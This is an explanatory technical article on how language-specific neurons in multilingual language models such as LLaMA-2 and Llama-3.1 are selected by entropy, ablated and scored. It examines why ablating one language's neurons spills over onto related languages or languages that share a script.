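# Spillover of language-specific neuron ablation onto related languages and languages that share a script

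## How language-specific neurons are found, switched off and scored

A multilingual language model uses a single set of parameters to predict text in many languages. Its developers do not assign any part of it to a particular language, so any specialization arises in training. Researchers look for this specialization by recording which of the model's internal units become active on text in each language. A small share of the units are active mostly on one, two or three languages, and these are called language-specific neurons. To test whether they matter, researchers usually ablate them, which means switching them off while the model runs, and measure how much worse the model then predicts each language.

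Ablating neurons picked for one language normally damages performance in that language most, but it often damages other languages too, an effect called spillover. Ablating French neurons can damage Spanish, and ablating Chinese neurons can damage Japanese. French and Spanish both descend from Latin and use its alphabet, while Chinese and Japanese are unrelated but share many characters. Spillover could therefore be due to shared ancestry or a shared script, or it could be an artefact of how researchers pick the neurons. Telling these explanations apart requires care over what an experiment selects, removes and measures.

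### Feed-forward neurons

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, followed by a feed-forward part, which transforms each token's vector separately. The language-specific neurons discussed here are in the feed-forward part.

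In its classic form the feed-forward part computes

h = act(x W₁) W₂

where x is the incoming vector of length d, W₁ is a weight matrix that expands it to 4d numbers, act is a non-linear function applied to each of those numbers, and W₂ brings the result back to length d. A neuron is one of the 4d numbers in the middle. It has a column of W₁, which fixes what it responds to, and a row of W₂, which is the vector it adds to the layer's output, scaled by its activation. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, the work from which most later experiments take their method, counted about 352,000 such neurons in the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA-2 and 2.29 million in the 70-billion version.

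LLaMA and many other recent models use a gated variant:

h = (act(x W₁) ⊗ x W₃) W₂

Here each neuron's activation, called the gate, multiplies a second number computed from the same input, and only the product goes on to W₂. Tang and colleagues count a neuron as firing on a token when its gate value is above zero, and ignore the second number. Counting positive products instead would reveal almost nothing about differences between languages. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in Llama-3.1-8B the product is positive about 50% of the time in every language, whereas the gate is positive about 25% of the time, at a rate that varies between languages.

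A neuron counted as "not firing" still adds a little to the output, because the activation function in these models returns a small negative number for a negative input.

### Selecting neurons by entropy

The standard selection rule is language activation probability entropy, or LAPE, which Tang and colleagues introduced. It goes as follows.

1. Run text in each language through the model and count, for every neuron, the share of tokens on which it fires. Tang and colleagues used 100 million tokens of Wikipedia per language. The result is a firing probability pₖ for each language k.
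2. Divide each pₖ by the sum of the neuron's firing probabilities over all languages. The resulting shares qₖ add up to one.
3. Compute the entropy of those shares, LAPE = −Σ qₖ ln qₖ. The score is zero if the neuron fires on one language only, and reaches the logarithm of the number of languages if it fires equally often on all of them.
4. Keep the 1% of neurons with the lowest scores.
5. Fix an activity threshold at the 95th percentile of all firing probabilities in the model, and assign each remaining neuron to every language on which it fires more often than that. Drop any neuron that passes for no language.

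The threshold was 0.515 in LLaMA-2 70B. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) gives 0.531 for CodeLlama 7B and 0.554 for Llama 3.1 8B, so a selected neuron typically has to fire on more than half of a language's tokens. The order of the steps varies a little. In *Language Arithmetics*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) first remove the weakly active neurons, then take the lowest 1% to 5% by entropy, and then apply the threshold language by language.

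In an example with invented numbers, a neuron fires with probability 0.6 on Spanish and 0.01 on each of Portuguese, German, Hindi, Japanese and Vietnamese. The probabilities sum to 0.65, so Spanish has a share of 0.923 and each of the others 0.0154. Spanish contributes 0.923 × 0.080 ≈ 0.07 to the entropy and the other five together contribute about 0.32, for a score of about 0.40. The maximum for six languages is ln 6, about 1.79.

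A

second neuron might fire with probability 0.6 on both Spanish and Portuguese and 0.01 on each of the other four languages. Those two would then have a share of 0.484 each, and the score would be about 0.86. That is twice the first neuron's score but less than half of the maximum.

| Firing probabilities | LAPE |
|---|---|
| 0.6 on Spanish, 0.01 on the other five | 0.40 |
| 0.06 on Spanish, 0.001 on the other five | 0.40 |
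| 0.6 on Spanish and Portuguese, 0.01 on the other four | 0.86 |
| 0.6 on Spanish, 0.4 on Portuguese, 0.01 on the other four | 0.86 |
| 0.6 on three languages, 0.01 on the other three | 1.18 |
| 0.6 on all six | 1.79 |

The second row shows why the rule needs an activity threshold. Entropy depends only on the ratios between the firing probabilities, so a neuron that hardly ever fires can score as well as one that fires often.

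The third row matters more for spillover. Step 4 selects the lowest-scoring 1% of neurons rather than those below a fixed score. If most of a model's neurons fire about equally often on every language, they score close to 1.79, and a neuron at 0.86 can easily fall within the lowest 1%. Step 5 then assigns it to both Spanish and Portuguese, so ablating the Spanish neurons also ablates one of the Portuguese neurons. The rule therefore allows languages to share neurons. Tang and colleagues acknowledge this, describing low-scoring neurons as ones that respond to "one or two languages". In LLaMA-2 70B, they selected about 23,000 neurons over seven languages (English, Chinese, French, Spanish, Vietnamese, Indonesian and Japanese), but the seven per-language sets add up to 34,527, so each selected neuron belongs to about 1.5 sets on average.

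The neuron in the fourth row fires on 60% of Spanish tokens and 40% of Portuguese ones, and its entropy is again 0.86. With a threshold of 0.515, the rule assigns it to Spanish alone. It is therefore not counted in the overlap, the number of neurons that Spanish and Portuguese have in common, but ablating the Spanish set still removes a neuron that is active on 40% of Portuguese tokens. Spillover, the damage to other languages, can thus be greater than the overlap suggests.

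Researchers who use the same score do not always assign neurons to languages in the same way. When *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* applies LAPE to Llama-3.1-8B as a baseline, the per-language counts add up to exactly the size of the selected pool, 4,587, so each neuron apparently went to only one language. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) likewise requires both low entropy and a dominant language. A one-language rule prevents the sets from overlapping, but their neurons can still fire for a second language, so spillover remains possible.

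Without the entropy step, the sets would overlap far more. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) uses as its baseline all the neurons that are active throughout every sentence of a language's dataset, and these sets are large and overlapping. Tang and colleagues also tried replacing the firing probability with the neuron's average activation value, keeping the rest of the calculation the same. On LLaMA-2 7B, switching off the neurons this variant picked for Indonesian also damaged Spanish, an unrelated language that shares its alphabet, whereas the damage under LAPE was mostly limited to the target language. Changing the selection rule is therefore enough to produce spillover in the same model. A neuron's LAPE score also depends on which languages are included in the calculation. A few newer methods don't use firing rates at all. For example, *CRANE* (Le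 and Li, 2026) ranks neurons by how much they contribute to the model's output.

### Zero ablation and the damage matrix

To ablate a set of neurons, the experimenter runs the model and sets the neurons' activations to zero on every token. In a gated layer, setting the gate to zero makes the whole product zero, which removes the neuron's vector from the layer's output. The weights don't change, so the model returns to normal once the intervention stops. Researchers usually use zero, but some doubt that a zero activation means the neuron is "off", and several use an average activation instead.

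Ablating a neuron removes everything it does, including functions unrelated to the language it was selected for. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. One reason may be superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has neurons, so features share neurons and interfere with one another. Researchers have studied superposition in toy networks.

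The results form a square matrix, where the cell in row i and column j holds the change in performance on language j after ablating the neurons for language i. With seven languages, this takes eight rounds of measurement, one on the untouched model and one for each set of neurons. The diagonal cells show the damage to each language from ablating its own neurons, and the off-diagonal cells show spillover. The matrix need not be symmetric. Ablating Spanish neurons may hurt Portuguese more than ablating Portuguese neurons hurts Spanish, because the two sets differ in size and the model may depend on them to different degrees.

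Differences in the number of neurons ablated make it harder to compare effects between languages. The LAPE sets in Llama-3.1-8B range from 61 neurons for English to 1,057 for Indonesian, and a larger set will tend to do more harm across languages. For this reason, Tang and colleagues also ablated randomly chosen neurons, and the results indicate that the effect depends on which neurons are ablated as well as how many. GPT-4 graded LLaMA-2 70B's answers to open questions from 1 to 10, and the average for Chinese fell from 4.30 to 4.18 with random neurons off and to 2.46 with the Chinese neurons off.

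### Perplexity, and why to take logarithms

Most of the matrices measure damage in perplexity. When a language model reads a text, it gives a probability to each token before seeing it. The loss on that token is the negative logarithm of the probability, and perplexity is the exponential of the average loss:

perplexity = exp( average of −ln P(token) )

A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. Higher perplexity is worse. Tang and colleagues measured perplexity on a million tokens of Wikipedia text per language, all from after September 2022 so that the models could not have trained on it.

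The simplest entry for the matrix is the perplexity after ablation minus the perplexity before, which is how *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Mondal, Sen and colleagues, 2025) defines its matrix. But languages start from very different perplexities, so raw differences can mislead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an ablation raises language B's perplexity from 5 to 10 and language C's from 40 to 50. The raw differences are 5 and 10, which makes the damage to C look twice as large, even though B's perplexity has doubled and C's has risen by a quarter. The logarithm of the ratio corrects for the different starting points, giving ln(10/5) = 0.69 for B and ln(50/40) = 0.22 for C. Because the logarithm of perplexity is the average loss per token, the log ratio is the rise in that loss. In this example, the model now gives B's actual tokens half their previous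 probability (in the geometric mean) and C's tokens four fifths.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) suppressed the sparse autoencoder features that all 15 of their languages shared in Llama 3.2 1B. These features are directions in the model's activations, learned by an auxiliary network that is trained so that only a few are active at once. At the strongest setting, the score for English rose from 40.09 to 44.06 and the score for French from 18.37 to 20.21. The log ratios are nearly equal, at 0.094 for English and 0.095 for French, as one would hope for features that serve every language alike. Subtracting the scores instead makes the damage to English look about twice as large, at 3.97 points against 1.84.

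Raw differences can also hide spillover, making a matrix look cleanly diagonal even when related languages are substantially damaged. Perplexity grows exponentially with the loss, so severe damage on the diagonal, where a language loses its own neurons, dwarfs everything else. Suppose a language's perplexity starts at 10, rises to 1,000 when its own neurons are switched off, and rises to 30 when a relative's are. By subtraction, switching off the relative's neurons does 20/990 of the damage, or 2%, and the cell looks blank on a heat map. By log ratio, it does ln 3 / ln 100, or 24%. Changes of this size do occur, and Andrylie and colleagues had to cap the colour scale of their perplexity heat maps at 1,000.

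Taking logarithms does not make scores fully comparable between languages. Loss is averaged per token, and a tokeniser that covers a script poorly splits its words into many small pieces, some of which are easy to predict from the piece before. The same rise in loss per token may therefore reflect different losses of competence in different languages. This is a reason to compare the effects of different ablations on the same language where possible.

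### Two measures of spillover

Write D(A→B) for the log perplexity ratio of language B when the neurons of language A are off. The first measure is relative spillover:

relative spillover = D(A→B) / D(B→B)

Spillover from language A to language B can be measured as the damage to B from ablating A's neurons, as a share of the damage to B from ablating B's own. A value of 50% means that ablating the Spanish neurons harms the model's Portuguese half as much as ablating the Portuguese neurons does. Both measurements use the same language, text and tokeniser, so most of the differences between languages cancel out.

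The second is excess spillover:

excess spillover = D(A→B) − average of D(U→B) over unrelated languages U

"Unrelated" languages here are those that neither belong to B's language family nor share its script. Switching off their neurons gives a baseline for how much worse the model gets at B when any language's neurons are switched off. Only damage beyond that baseline is evidence of a specific link between A and B.

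The two measures can give different results, which is when having both is useful. In the following invented example, B is a robust language with a close relative, A, and C is a fragile language that any intervention disturbs.

| Perplexity | Language B | Language C |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | 10 | 10 |
| Own neurons off | 40 | 14 |
| Relative's neurons off | 20 | 12 |
| Unrelated languages' neurons off | 11 | 12 |
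| Relative spillover | 50% | 54% |
| Excess spillover | 0.60 | 0.00 |

C has slightly more spillover than B by the first measure but none by the second, because switching off the neurons of unrelated languages harms C just as much. Only the result for B suggests that the model stores two related languages together.

Relative spillover also becomes meaningless when its denominator is close to zero, which happens regularly for English. According to *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification*, zeroing the 61 LAPE neurons for English in Llama-3.1-8B raised the English loss by only 0.004. If zeroing another language's neurons raised it by 0.002, relative spillover would be 50% even though both increases are tiny, so only the excess is informative in such cases. English also had the smallest set in LLaMA-2 70B, with 836 neurons, while each of the other six languages had about 5,000 or more.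 Tang and colleagues suspect that the dominant language of the training data needs fewer neurons of its own.

Published summary scores cannot replace these pairwise measures because they measure only how selective a set of neurons is overall. The selectivity score in *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* divides the damage to the target languages by the average damage to the rest. Suppose that one of seven languages loses 1.0 from its own ablation, a sister language loses 0.5, and the other five lose nothing. The average loss over the six bystanders is 0.083, so the selectivity is 12, a respectable figure that hides the sister language's loss. Le and Li use a score that reflects this loss more clearly. One of its two components divides the damage to the target by the sum of that damage and the worst damage to any other language, which here would be 1.0/1.5, or 0.67. Their score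 still doesn't identify which other language was damaged most, which is needed to study the effects of kinship and script.

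## Chinese with Japanese, and French with Spanish, in LLaMA-2

Tang and colleagues were the first to find this kind of spillover, between Chinese and Japanese and between French and Spanish. They applied LAPE to LLaMA-2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and to a 7-billion-parameter version of BLOOM, which was trained on a more balanced mix of languages. In a revised version of the paper, they added several other models, including Mistral, OPT and Phi-2.

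Of the seven languages, only French and Spanish are closely related. English is a more distant relative of both and shares their alphabet. Vietnamese and Indonesian also use the Latin alphabet but belong to two other language families. Japanese combines Chinese characters with two syllabic scripts of its own. English makes up 89.7% of LLaMA-2's training data, and none of the other six makes up more than 0.16%. BLOOM's training data contained no Japanese, so spillover between Chinese and Japanese can be tested only in the other models.

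### Damage to perplexity

In Tang and colleagues' heat maps of perplexity damage, most of the damage lay on the diagonal, where the ablated language and the tested language are the same. They point out Chinese and Japanese as an exception, because ablating either language's neurons also damaged the other. About 25% of the neurons they had selected for the two languages were the same, or roughly 1,300 neurons if that percentage refers to each language's set in the 70B model. They thought this was probably because the two languages share many characters.

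They did not test this explanation. Japanese has borrowed many words from Chinese and usually writes them in Chinese characters, so a neuron that fires on both languages could be responding to the characters or to the words. Chinese and Japanese belong to different language families, so common ancestry does not explain the overlap.

Tang and colleagues tested French in a separate experiment on the 70B model. They varied the proportion of lowest-entropy neurons they selected from 0 to 10%, rather than fixing it at 1%, and ablated those assigned to French. As the number of neurons grew, French perplexity rose sharply. Spanish perplexity also rose, while the other languages changed relatively little. They say they expected the Spanish result because the two languages are related.

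A looser cutoff includes neurons with higher entropy, which fire on more languages, so some spread is expected as the proportion rises. The difference between languages is more informative, since the damage reached Spanish but largely spared Vietnamese and Indonesian, which also use the Latin alphabet. A shared alphabet is therefore not enough to explain the damage to Spanish. French and Spanish also have similar grammar and thousands of similarly spelled words, and this experiment can't separate the effects of grammar and vocabulary.

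### Damage to written answers

The most detailed results are GPT-4's grades, on a ten-point scale, of the 70B model's writing. Tang and colleagues took open-ended chatbot prompts from the Vicuna dataset, left out those on mathematics and coding, and had GPT-4 translate the rest into six languages. The test did not include English. LLaMA-2 answered by choosing the most probable token at each step, with a small penalty for repetition.

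The paper gives only the average grades, so the differences in the table below, and the shares and averages that follow, are new calculations from those grades. Each difference is the untouched model's grade minus the grade after ablation for the same language, so a positive number is a loss and a negative number is a gain.

| Neurons ablated | Chinese | Japanese | French | Spanish | Vietnamese | Indonesian |
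|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (grade, not loss) | 4.30 | 2.86 | 4.19 | 3.51 | 3.70 | 4.16 |
| Random | 0.12 | −0.13 | −0.03 | 0.16 | 0.17 | −0.26 |
| Chinese | 1.84 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| Japanese | 1.09 | 1.02 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| French | 0.61 | 0.10 | 1.69 | 1.22 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| Spanish | 0.79 | 0.30 | 1.62 | 1.50 | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| Vietnamese | 0.37 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 0.96 | 0.57 |
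| Indonesian | 0.63 | 0.06 | 1.09 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 1.32 |

As with perplexity, it is safest to read down a column, comparing how different ablations affect the same language. Japanese, for example, started from a much lower grade than Chinese, so its grade had less room to fall. In every column, the largest loss comes from ablating the language's own neurons. In the Chinese, Japanese, French and Spanish columns, the second largest comes from ablating the expected partner's neurons. Each column has five candidates for second place, so if second place were random, the expected partner would take it in all four columns about once in 625 times.

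The two measures of spillover from the previous section also apply to grades, with the loss in points replacing the log perplexity ratio. The French grade falls from 4.19 to 2.57 when the Spanish neurons are off, a loss of 1.62, and to 2.50 when the French neurons are off, a loss of 1.69. Relative spillover is 1.62/1.69, or 96%. Chinese and Japanese are the languages that share neither family nor script with French. Turning off their neurons lowers the French grade by 0.565 points on average, so the excess is 1.06.

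| Neurons ablated | Language graded | Untouched | Own neurons off | Partner's neurons off | Relative spillover | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | French | 4.19 | 2.50 | 2.57 | 96% | 1.06 |
| French | Spanish | 3.51 | 2.01 | 2.29 | 81% | 0.73 |
| Japanese | Chinese | 4.30 | 2.46 | 3.21 | 59% | 0.49 |
| Chinese | Japanese | 2.86 | 1.84 | 2.31 | 54% | 0.41 |

By these grades, ablating the Spanish neurons harms the model's French almost as much as ablating the French neurons does. Chinese and Japanese are clearly linked too, but each loses only a little over half as much when the other's neurons are ablated as when its own are. That fraction is still about twice the share of neurons they have in common, which is 25%. Damage need not be proportional to the number of neurons ablated, but part of the gap could come from neurons that the rule assigned to only one of the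 two languages although they also fire fairly often on the other.

The near-equality for French does not seem to be a floor effect. Spanish and Japanese fell to 2.01 and 1.84 when their own neurons were turned off, so French, at 2.50, could have fallen further.

### The Latin alphabet without kinship

The grades suggest a larger role for a shared alphabet than the French perplexity experiment, which suggested that it does little by itself. French loses 1.00 point when the Vietnamese neurons are off and 1.09 when the Indonesian neurons are off, but only 0.63 and 0.50 when the Chinese and Japanese neurons are off. In the same order, Spanish loses 1.02, 0.84, 0.55 and 0.44. Vietnamese loses between 0.49 and 0.69 from the three other Latin-script sets, but only 0.06 from the Chinese set and 0.21 from the Japanese set. Vietnamese has borrowed heavily from Chinese but now writes those words in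 Latin letters, so its small loss from the Chinese set is evidence against borrowed vocabulary causing spillover when the spelling differs.

Set size does not explain this. The Vietnamese set is the smallest of the six, with 4,980 neurons, but ablating it harms French and Spanish far more than ablating the 5,153 Chinese or 5,216 Japanese neurons does.

Dividing the French loss into steps roughly separates the effects of alphabet and kinship. Ablating a language with a different script and family lowers the French score by 0.565 points on average. Ablating an unrelated language with the same alphabet lowers it by 1.045, which is 0.48 more, and ablating Spanish lowers it by 1.62, a further 0.575. For Spanish, the corresponding losses are 0.495, 0.93 and 1.22, so the alphabet step (0.435) is larger than the kinship step (0.29). Averaged over both languages, the two steps are about equal. This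 division is only suggestive, because it relies on one related pair and two unrelated Latin-script languages.

Indonesian is an exception. On average, it loses no more from ablating the neurons of languages that share its alphabet than from ablating those of languages that do not. It loses 0.57 when the French neurons are ablated, 0.82 with Spanish and 0.57 with Vietnamese, an average of 0.65. With Chinese and Japanese, which use other scripts, it loses 0.60 and 0.79, an average of 0.70.

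Tang and colleagues list how many neurons specific to each language are in each of the 70B model's 80 layers. Layers 57 to 61 hold 866 of the French neurons, 906 of the Spanish and 803 of the Indonesian, but only 388 of the Vietnamese, 241 of the Chinese and 239 of the Japanese. The last two layers hold 934 of the Chinese neurons and 840 of the Japanese, but only 371 to 483 for each of the other four languages. Languages with a common script thus tend to have their neurons at similar depths. These counts do not measure overlap, since two languages can have neurons in the same layers without sharing any, but they are what one would expect if much of the specialization concerned written forms. Tang and colleagues think the top layers need language-specific neurons because the model converts its internal representation into words of a particular vocabulary there.

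### How far the grades can be trusted

Tang and colleagues give no error bars. The best available guide to the noise is the row for random neurons, which was not in their first version. Grades in that row rose or fell by 0.15 points on average and by 0.26 at most. There is no reason to think that switching off random neurons improves a model's Indonesian, so the 0.26 gain there is probably noise, either in GPT-4's grading or from small changes that altered some answers.

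With a margin of error of 0.26, the loss in French from ablating the Spanish neurons is between 1.36 and 1.88, or 80% to 111% of the loss from ablating the French ones. The Spanish neurons may therefore do slightly less harm to French than its own neurons do, or slightly more. For the loss in Japanese from the Chinese neurons, the same margin gives 28% to 79%. These ranges allow for error only in the numerator and rest on a single row, so the real uncertainty could be larger. The French–Spanish effect is well above the margin. The excess of 0.41 for Japanese is also above it, though not by much.

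The random row is also a weak baseline for spillover because its six changes almost cancel out, whereas ablating any set of language-specific neurons lowers the grade of every language. The average loss is 0.42 points over the 16 combinations of languages that share neither script nor family, and all 16 would look like some spillover when compared with random neurons. One plausible source of this loss is neurons that fire on three or more of the smaller languages.

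The grades also depend little on whether an answer is in the right language. In another experiment, Tang and colleagues raised the activations of a language's neurons to their average value on that language. The share of Indonesian questions that LLaMA-2 answered in Indonesian rose from 40% to 99%, but the grade rose only from 4.16 to 4.28. For Vietnamese, the share rose from 60% to 97% and the grade fell slightly, from 3.70 to 3.57. So the unmodified model answered most of the Indonesian questions in some other language, and GPT-4 hardly marked it down. Grades for such answers are a poor measure of the model's Indonesian, which may be why Indonesian does not follow the pattern of the other Latin-script languages. The problem is smaller for Chinese, French, Spanish and Japanese, where between 73% and 87% of the answers were in the right language.

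This may also affect the own-language losses. If a model that has lost its Spanish neurons switches to fluent English, GPT-4 may score the answer too high, and the loss will look smaller than it is. Relative spillover would then be overstated.

### Simplified Chinese turns into Traditional

One answer shows more directly what the Chinese neurons do. The question, in Simplified Chinese, asked the model to imagine reaching the summit of Mount Everest and to describe its emotions and the view. The unmodified model answered in Simplified Chinese. With the Chinese neurons off, it began with nearly the same sentence in Traditional characters, repeated the content in English, and continued in Traditional Chinese. The second time it named the mountain, it wrote 珠my朗ma峰 instead of 珠穆朗瑪峰.

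Simplified and Traditional Chinese are two ways of writing the same language. The word for "excited" is 兴奋 in Simplified characters and 興奮 in Traditional ones. Tang and colleagues correctly call the result a severe loss of ability in Simplified Chinese, but the model still answered the question in grammatical Chinese. It mainly lost the tendency to write Simplified characters. If the ablated neurons had carried Chinese grammar or the meanings of Chinese words, Traditional Chinese should have broken down as well. The example fits the idea that many of these neurons help select written forms. This would also explain why they matter for Japanese, which uses many of the same forms.

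It is a single answer, and Tang and colleagues do not report how often the model switched to Traditional characters, but later experiments have produced similar output. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* reports that ablating neurons that respond more to a language's spelling than to its word order put Latin letters inside words of another script but preserved fluency. In *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025), ablating neurons that help move the model's representation towards the output language often produced gibberish in Llama-3-8B, but sometimes a coherent answer in another language. That language tended to be close to the original, such as Chinese in place of Japanese. English also replaced Italian, but this could equally be a return to the model's dominant language.

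### Overlap under a stricter rule

Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024), in *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, selected neurons differently and found much less sharing. They fed each model 500 texts in each of six languages (English, German, French, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese) and averaged every neuron's output over each text. To score a neuron for French, for example, they measured how well its average output ranked the French texts above the other 2,500. For each language they kept the 1,000 highest-scoring and the 1,000 lowest-scoring neurons, because a neuron whose output is reliably lower on French texts also identifies French.

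This rule tends to exclude neurons shared between languages. If a neuron responds equally to French and Spanish, the 500 Spanish texts rank alongside the 500 French ones, so the neuron is a mediocre detector of either language. LAPE can assign such a neuron to both, so it is unsurprising that Kojima and colleagues report an overlap of less than 5% for every pair, while Tang and colleagues found 25% for Chinese and Japanese. The two groups also count different sets of neurons. Kojima and colleagues count 1.36 million neurons in the 7B version of LLaMA-2, almost four times Tang and colleagues' 352,000, apparently because they include the outputs of the attention layers.

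French and Spanish nevertheless stand out in several of the models. The table gives overlaps out of 2,000 neurons for BLOOM and for XGLM, a family of multilingual models from Meta. The last column, which is not from the paper, is the overlap expected if both sets were drawn at random from the whole model (2,000² divided by the number of neurons).

| Model | French–Spanish | Chinese–Japanese | Expected by chance |
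|---|---|---|---|
| XGLM 564M | 57 | 27 | 18 |
| XGLM 1.7B | 60 | 30 | 9 |
| XGLM 2.9B | 28 | 30 | 5 |
| BLOOM 560M | 168 | 5 | 18 |
| BLOOM 1.7B | 140 | 8 | 9 |
| BLOOM 3B | 98 | 11 | 6 |

In the two smaller BLOOM models, French and Spanish share 8.4% and 7.0% of their neurons, above the paper's stated upper limit of 5%. They share more neurons than any other pair in all three BLOOM models. Chinese and Japanese share few neurons in these models, as expected, since BLOOM's listed training data includes no Japanese. If the models were trained on almost no Japanese, sharing characters is evidently not enough to make the two languages share neurons.

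XGLM was trained on both Chinese and Japanese. Their overlap is the largest of any pair in the 2.9B model but is not unusual in the 564M model, where French and Chinese share the most neurons, at 93. French and Chinese are unrelated and use different scripts, so their overlap may come from the way the neuron sets are built. A neuron that is among the best detectors of French and the worst detectors of Chinese appears in both sets, even though it responds to the two languages in opposite ways.

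In LLaMA-2 7B, by contrast, Kojima and colleagues found more overlap between Chinese and Japanese than between any other two languages. French and Spanish shared 34 neurons. Like Tang and colleagues, they suggest that shared characters cause the Chinese-Japanese overlap, but they add that the pattern does not hold in every model. *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?* (2024) reports a similar result for French and Spanish using another method of selecting neurons. In Mistral and in Vicuna, a chatbot built on LLaMA, neurons overlapped more between languages of the same family, such as French, Spanish and English. All three use the Latin alphabet, so this result does not separate the effect of family from that of script either.

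Kojima and colleagues also tested whether their neurons affect what the model writes. Instead of ablating a language's neurons, they fixed them at their median values on texts in that language. When a prompt asked LLaMA-2 7B to translate an English sentence into Japanese, fixing the German, French or Spanish neurons this way changed the output language in only 2 or 3% of cases, while fixing the Chinese neurons produced Chinese in 96%. When the prompt asked for German, fixing the Chinese neurons produced Chinese in only 2%. These results support the link between Chinese and Japanese without disabling any neurons, though they don't show damage spilling over from one language to the other. Kojima and colleagues did not try prompts asking for French or Spanish, so there is no comparable result for that pair.

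### Do larger models share fewer neurons?

Tang and colleagues' counts show no overall decrease in the sharing of neurons between languages as LLaMA-2 gets larger, although they write that neurons in larger models tend to specialize in a single language rather than two or more. Such specialization should reduce spillover as models grow. The sets for all seven languages add up to 5,024 neurons in the 7B version and 8,238 in the 13B version. If the rule selected 1% of the neurons each time, the average selected neuron belongs to 1.4 languages in the 7B version and 1.5 in the 13B version, no more than the 1.5 in the 70B version. These averages can hide changes in particular pairs of languages.

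Tang and colleagues seem to base the claim on the heat maps, which show raw differences in perplexity. Larger models usually start from a lower perplexity, which by itself makes those differences smaller. The grades come from the largest of the three models, where ablating the Spanish neurons harmed French almost as much as ablating the French ones. Tang and colleagues did not grade the 7B and 13B models this way, so spillover could have been even greater in those.

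Kojima and colleagues found that the overlap between French and Spanish neurons falls from 168 to 98 as BLOOM grows from 560 million to 3 billion parameters, and from 34 to 23 between the 7B and 13B versions of LLaMA-2. But they selected 2,000 neurons per language in every model, and two sets of fixed size overlap less by chance in a larger model. Relative to chance, the overlap in BLOOM rises from about 9 times the expected number to 17 times, and in LLaMA-2 it stays at about 12 times. These multiples are probably too high, because the selected neurons cluster in the first and last layers, which makes chance overlap more common. Even so, the falling counts are not evidence that French and Spanish separate as models grow.

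## Which languages share neurons in newer models

The LLaMA-2 experiments included one pair of closely related languages, French and Spanish, and one pair that share a non-Latin script, Chinese and Japanese. Later studies cover up to 21 languages at once. Most count shared neurons without ablating one language's neurons and testing another language, so they show possible spillover more often than actual spillover.

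### Germanic relatives and separate scripts

Gurgurov and colleagues applied LAPE to Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Nemo (12 billion parameters) and two sizes of Aya-Expanse, a model built for 23 languages. The largest overlaps they report are between Germanic languages. In Llama-3.1, Swedish and Danish share 290 neurons, reported as 76.3% of the Swedish set and 74.7% of the Danish set. Dutch and Afrikaans, which descends from Dutch, share 250, reported as 76.5% of the Dutch set and 59.0% of the Afrikaans set. The set sizes in the paper's appendix give lower percentages, 69% and 67% for the first pair and 69% and 55% for the second. Even these are far above the 25% reported for Chinese and Japanese in LLaMA-2.

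These overlap counts suggest what ablation would do. Ablating the Afrikaans neurons would also remove more than two thirds of the Dutch ones, while ablating the Dutch neurons would remove little more than half of the Afrikaans ones. Other things being equal, ablating the Afrikaans neurons should therefore damage Dutch more than ablating the Dutch neurons damages Afrikaans. Gurgurov and colleagues did not measure perplexity after ablation, so this prediction is untested in their models.

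Part of the overlap follows from the choice of languages. A neuron that fires equally on six languages and never on the rest scores 1.79. That is the maximum when only those six are compared, but the maximum among 21 languages is 3.04, so a neuron that fires equally on German, Dutch, Afrikaans, Danish, Norwegian and Swedish can look fairly specific. The set sizes for Llama-3.1 add up to 10,074, but 1% of the model's neurons is 4,587, so each selected neuron belongs to at least 2.2 sets on average. The average is about 1.5 in LLaMA-2 70B, where the pool had seven languages.

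Romance languages also share more neurons with one another than with most other languages, and Gurgurov and colleagues found that languages clustered by family in all four models. However, an earlier paper, *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?*, reports much less overlap in BLOOMZ, a BLOOM variant that supports 46 languages, than in Mistral or Vicuna. That paper selected neurons by a different method, so the difference may not come from the training data.

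Chinese, Tibetan and Hindi have many language-specific neurons in Llama-3.1 (681, 1,492 and 781) and share few of them with languages that use the Latin alphabet. Hindi is distantly related to the Germanic and Romance languages, so a distant relationship does not seem to produce much overlap across scripts. Gurgurov and colleagues suggest that complex writing systems need their own neurons, but their counts fit this only loosely. Russian and Arabic have 394 and 400 neurons, fewer than Turkish (476) or Maltese (617), which both use the Latin alphabet.

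The Tibetan set is the largest, with 1,492 neurons, yet Llama-3.1 performs poorly in Tibetan. It answered 31.6% of the Tibetan questions correctly on a four-option reading test, where guessing would give 25%. Most of these neurons probably respond to Tibetan characters, or to the fragments into which the tokeniser breaks them, rather than store a working knowledge of Tibetan grammar.

When Gurgurov and colleagues raised the cutoff from the lowest 1% of entropies to the lowest 5%, the Llama-3.1 neuron sets for the 13 Latin-script languages other than English grew by a factor of 5.8 to 8.4, compared with 2.7 to 4.8 for the seven languages with other scripts. The growth ranges of the two groups do not overlap in any of the four models, although Spanish and Russian are nearly equal in Aya-Expanse-32B. This difference is consistent with Latin-script languages relying more on shared neurons and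 languages in other scripts having more neurons of their own, because a looser cutoff admits neurons that fire on more languages.

Russian is the only language in the sample that uses Cyrillic, and Arabic, Hindi, Korean and Tibetan are also the only languages that use their scripts. A neuron that responds to Cyrillic letters will look specific to Russian because the sample has no Ukrainian or Bulgarian text to activate it. Fourteen of the 21 languages use the Latin alphabet, so a neuron that responds to Latin letters is more likely to be counted as shared. The lack of overlap across scripts is informative, but it doesn't show that Russian or Hindi neurons respond only to those languages.

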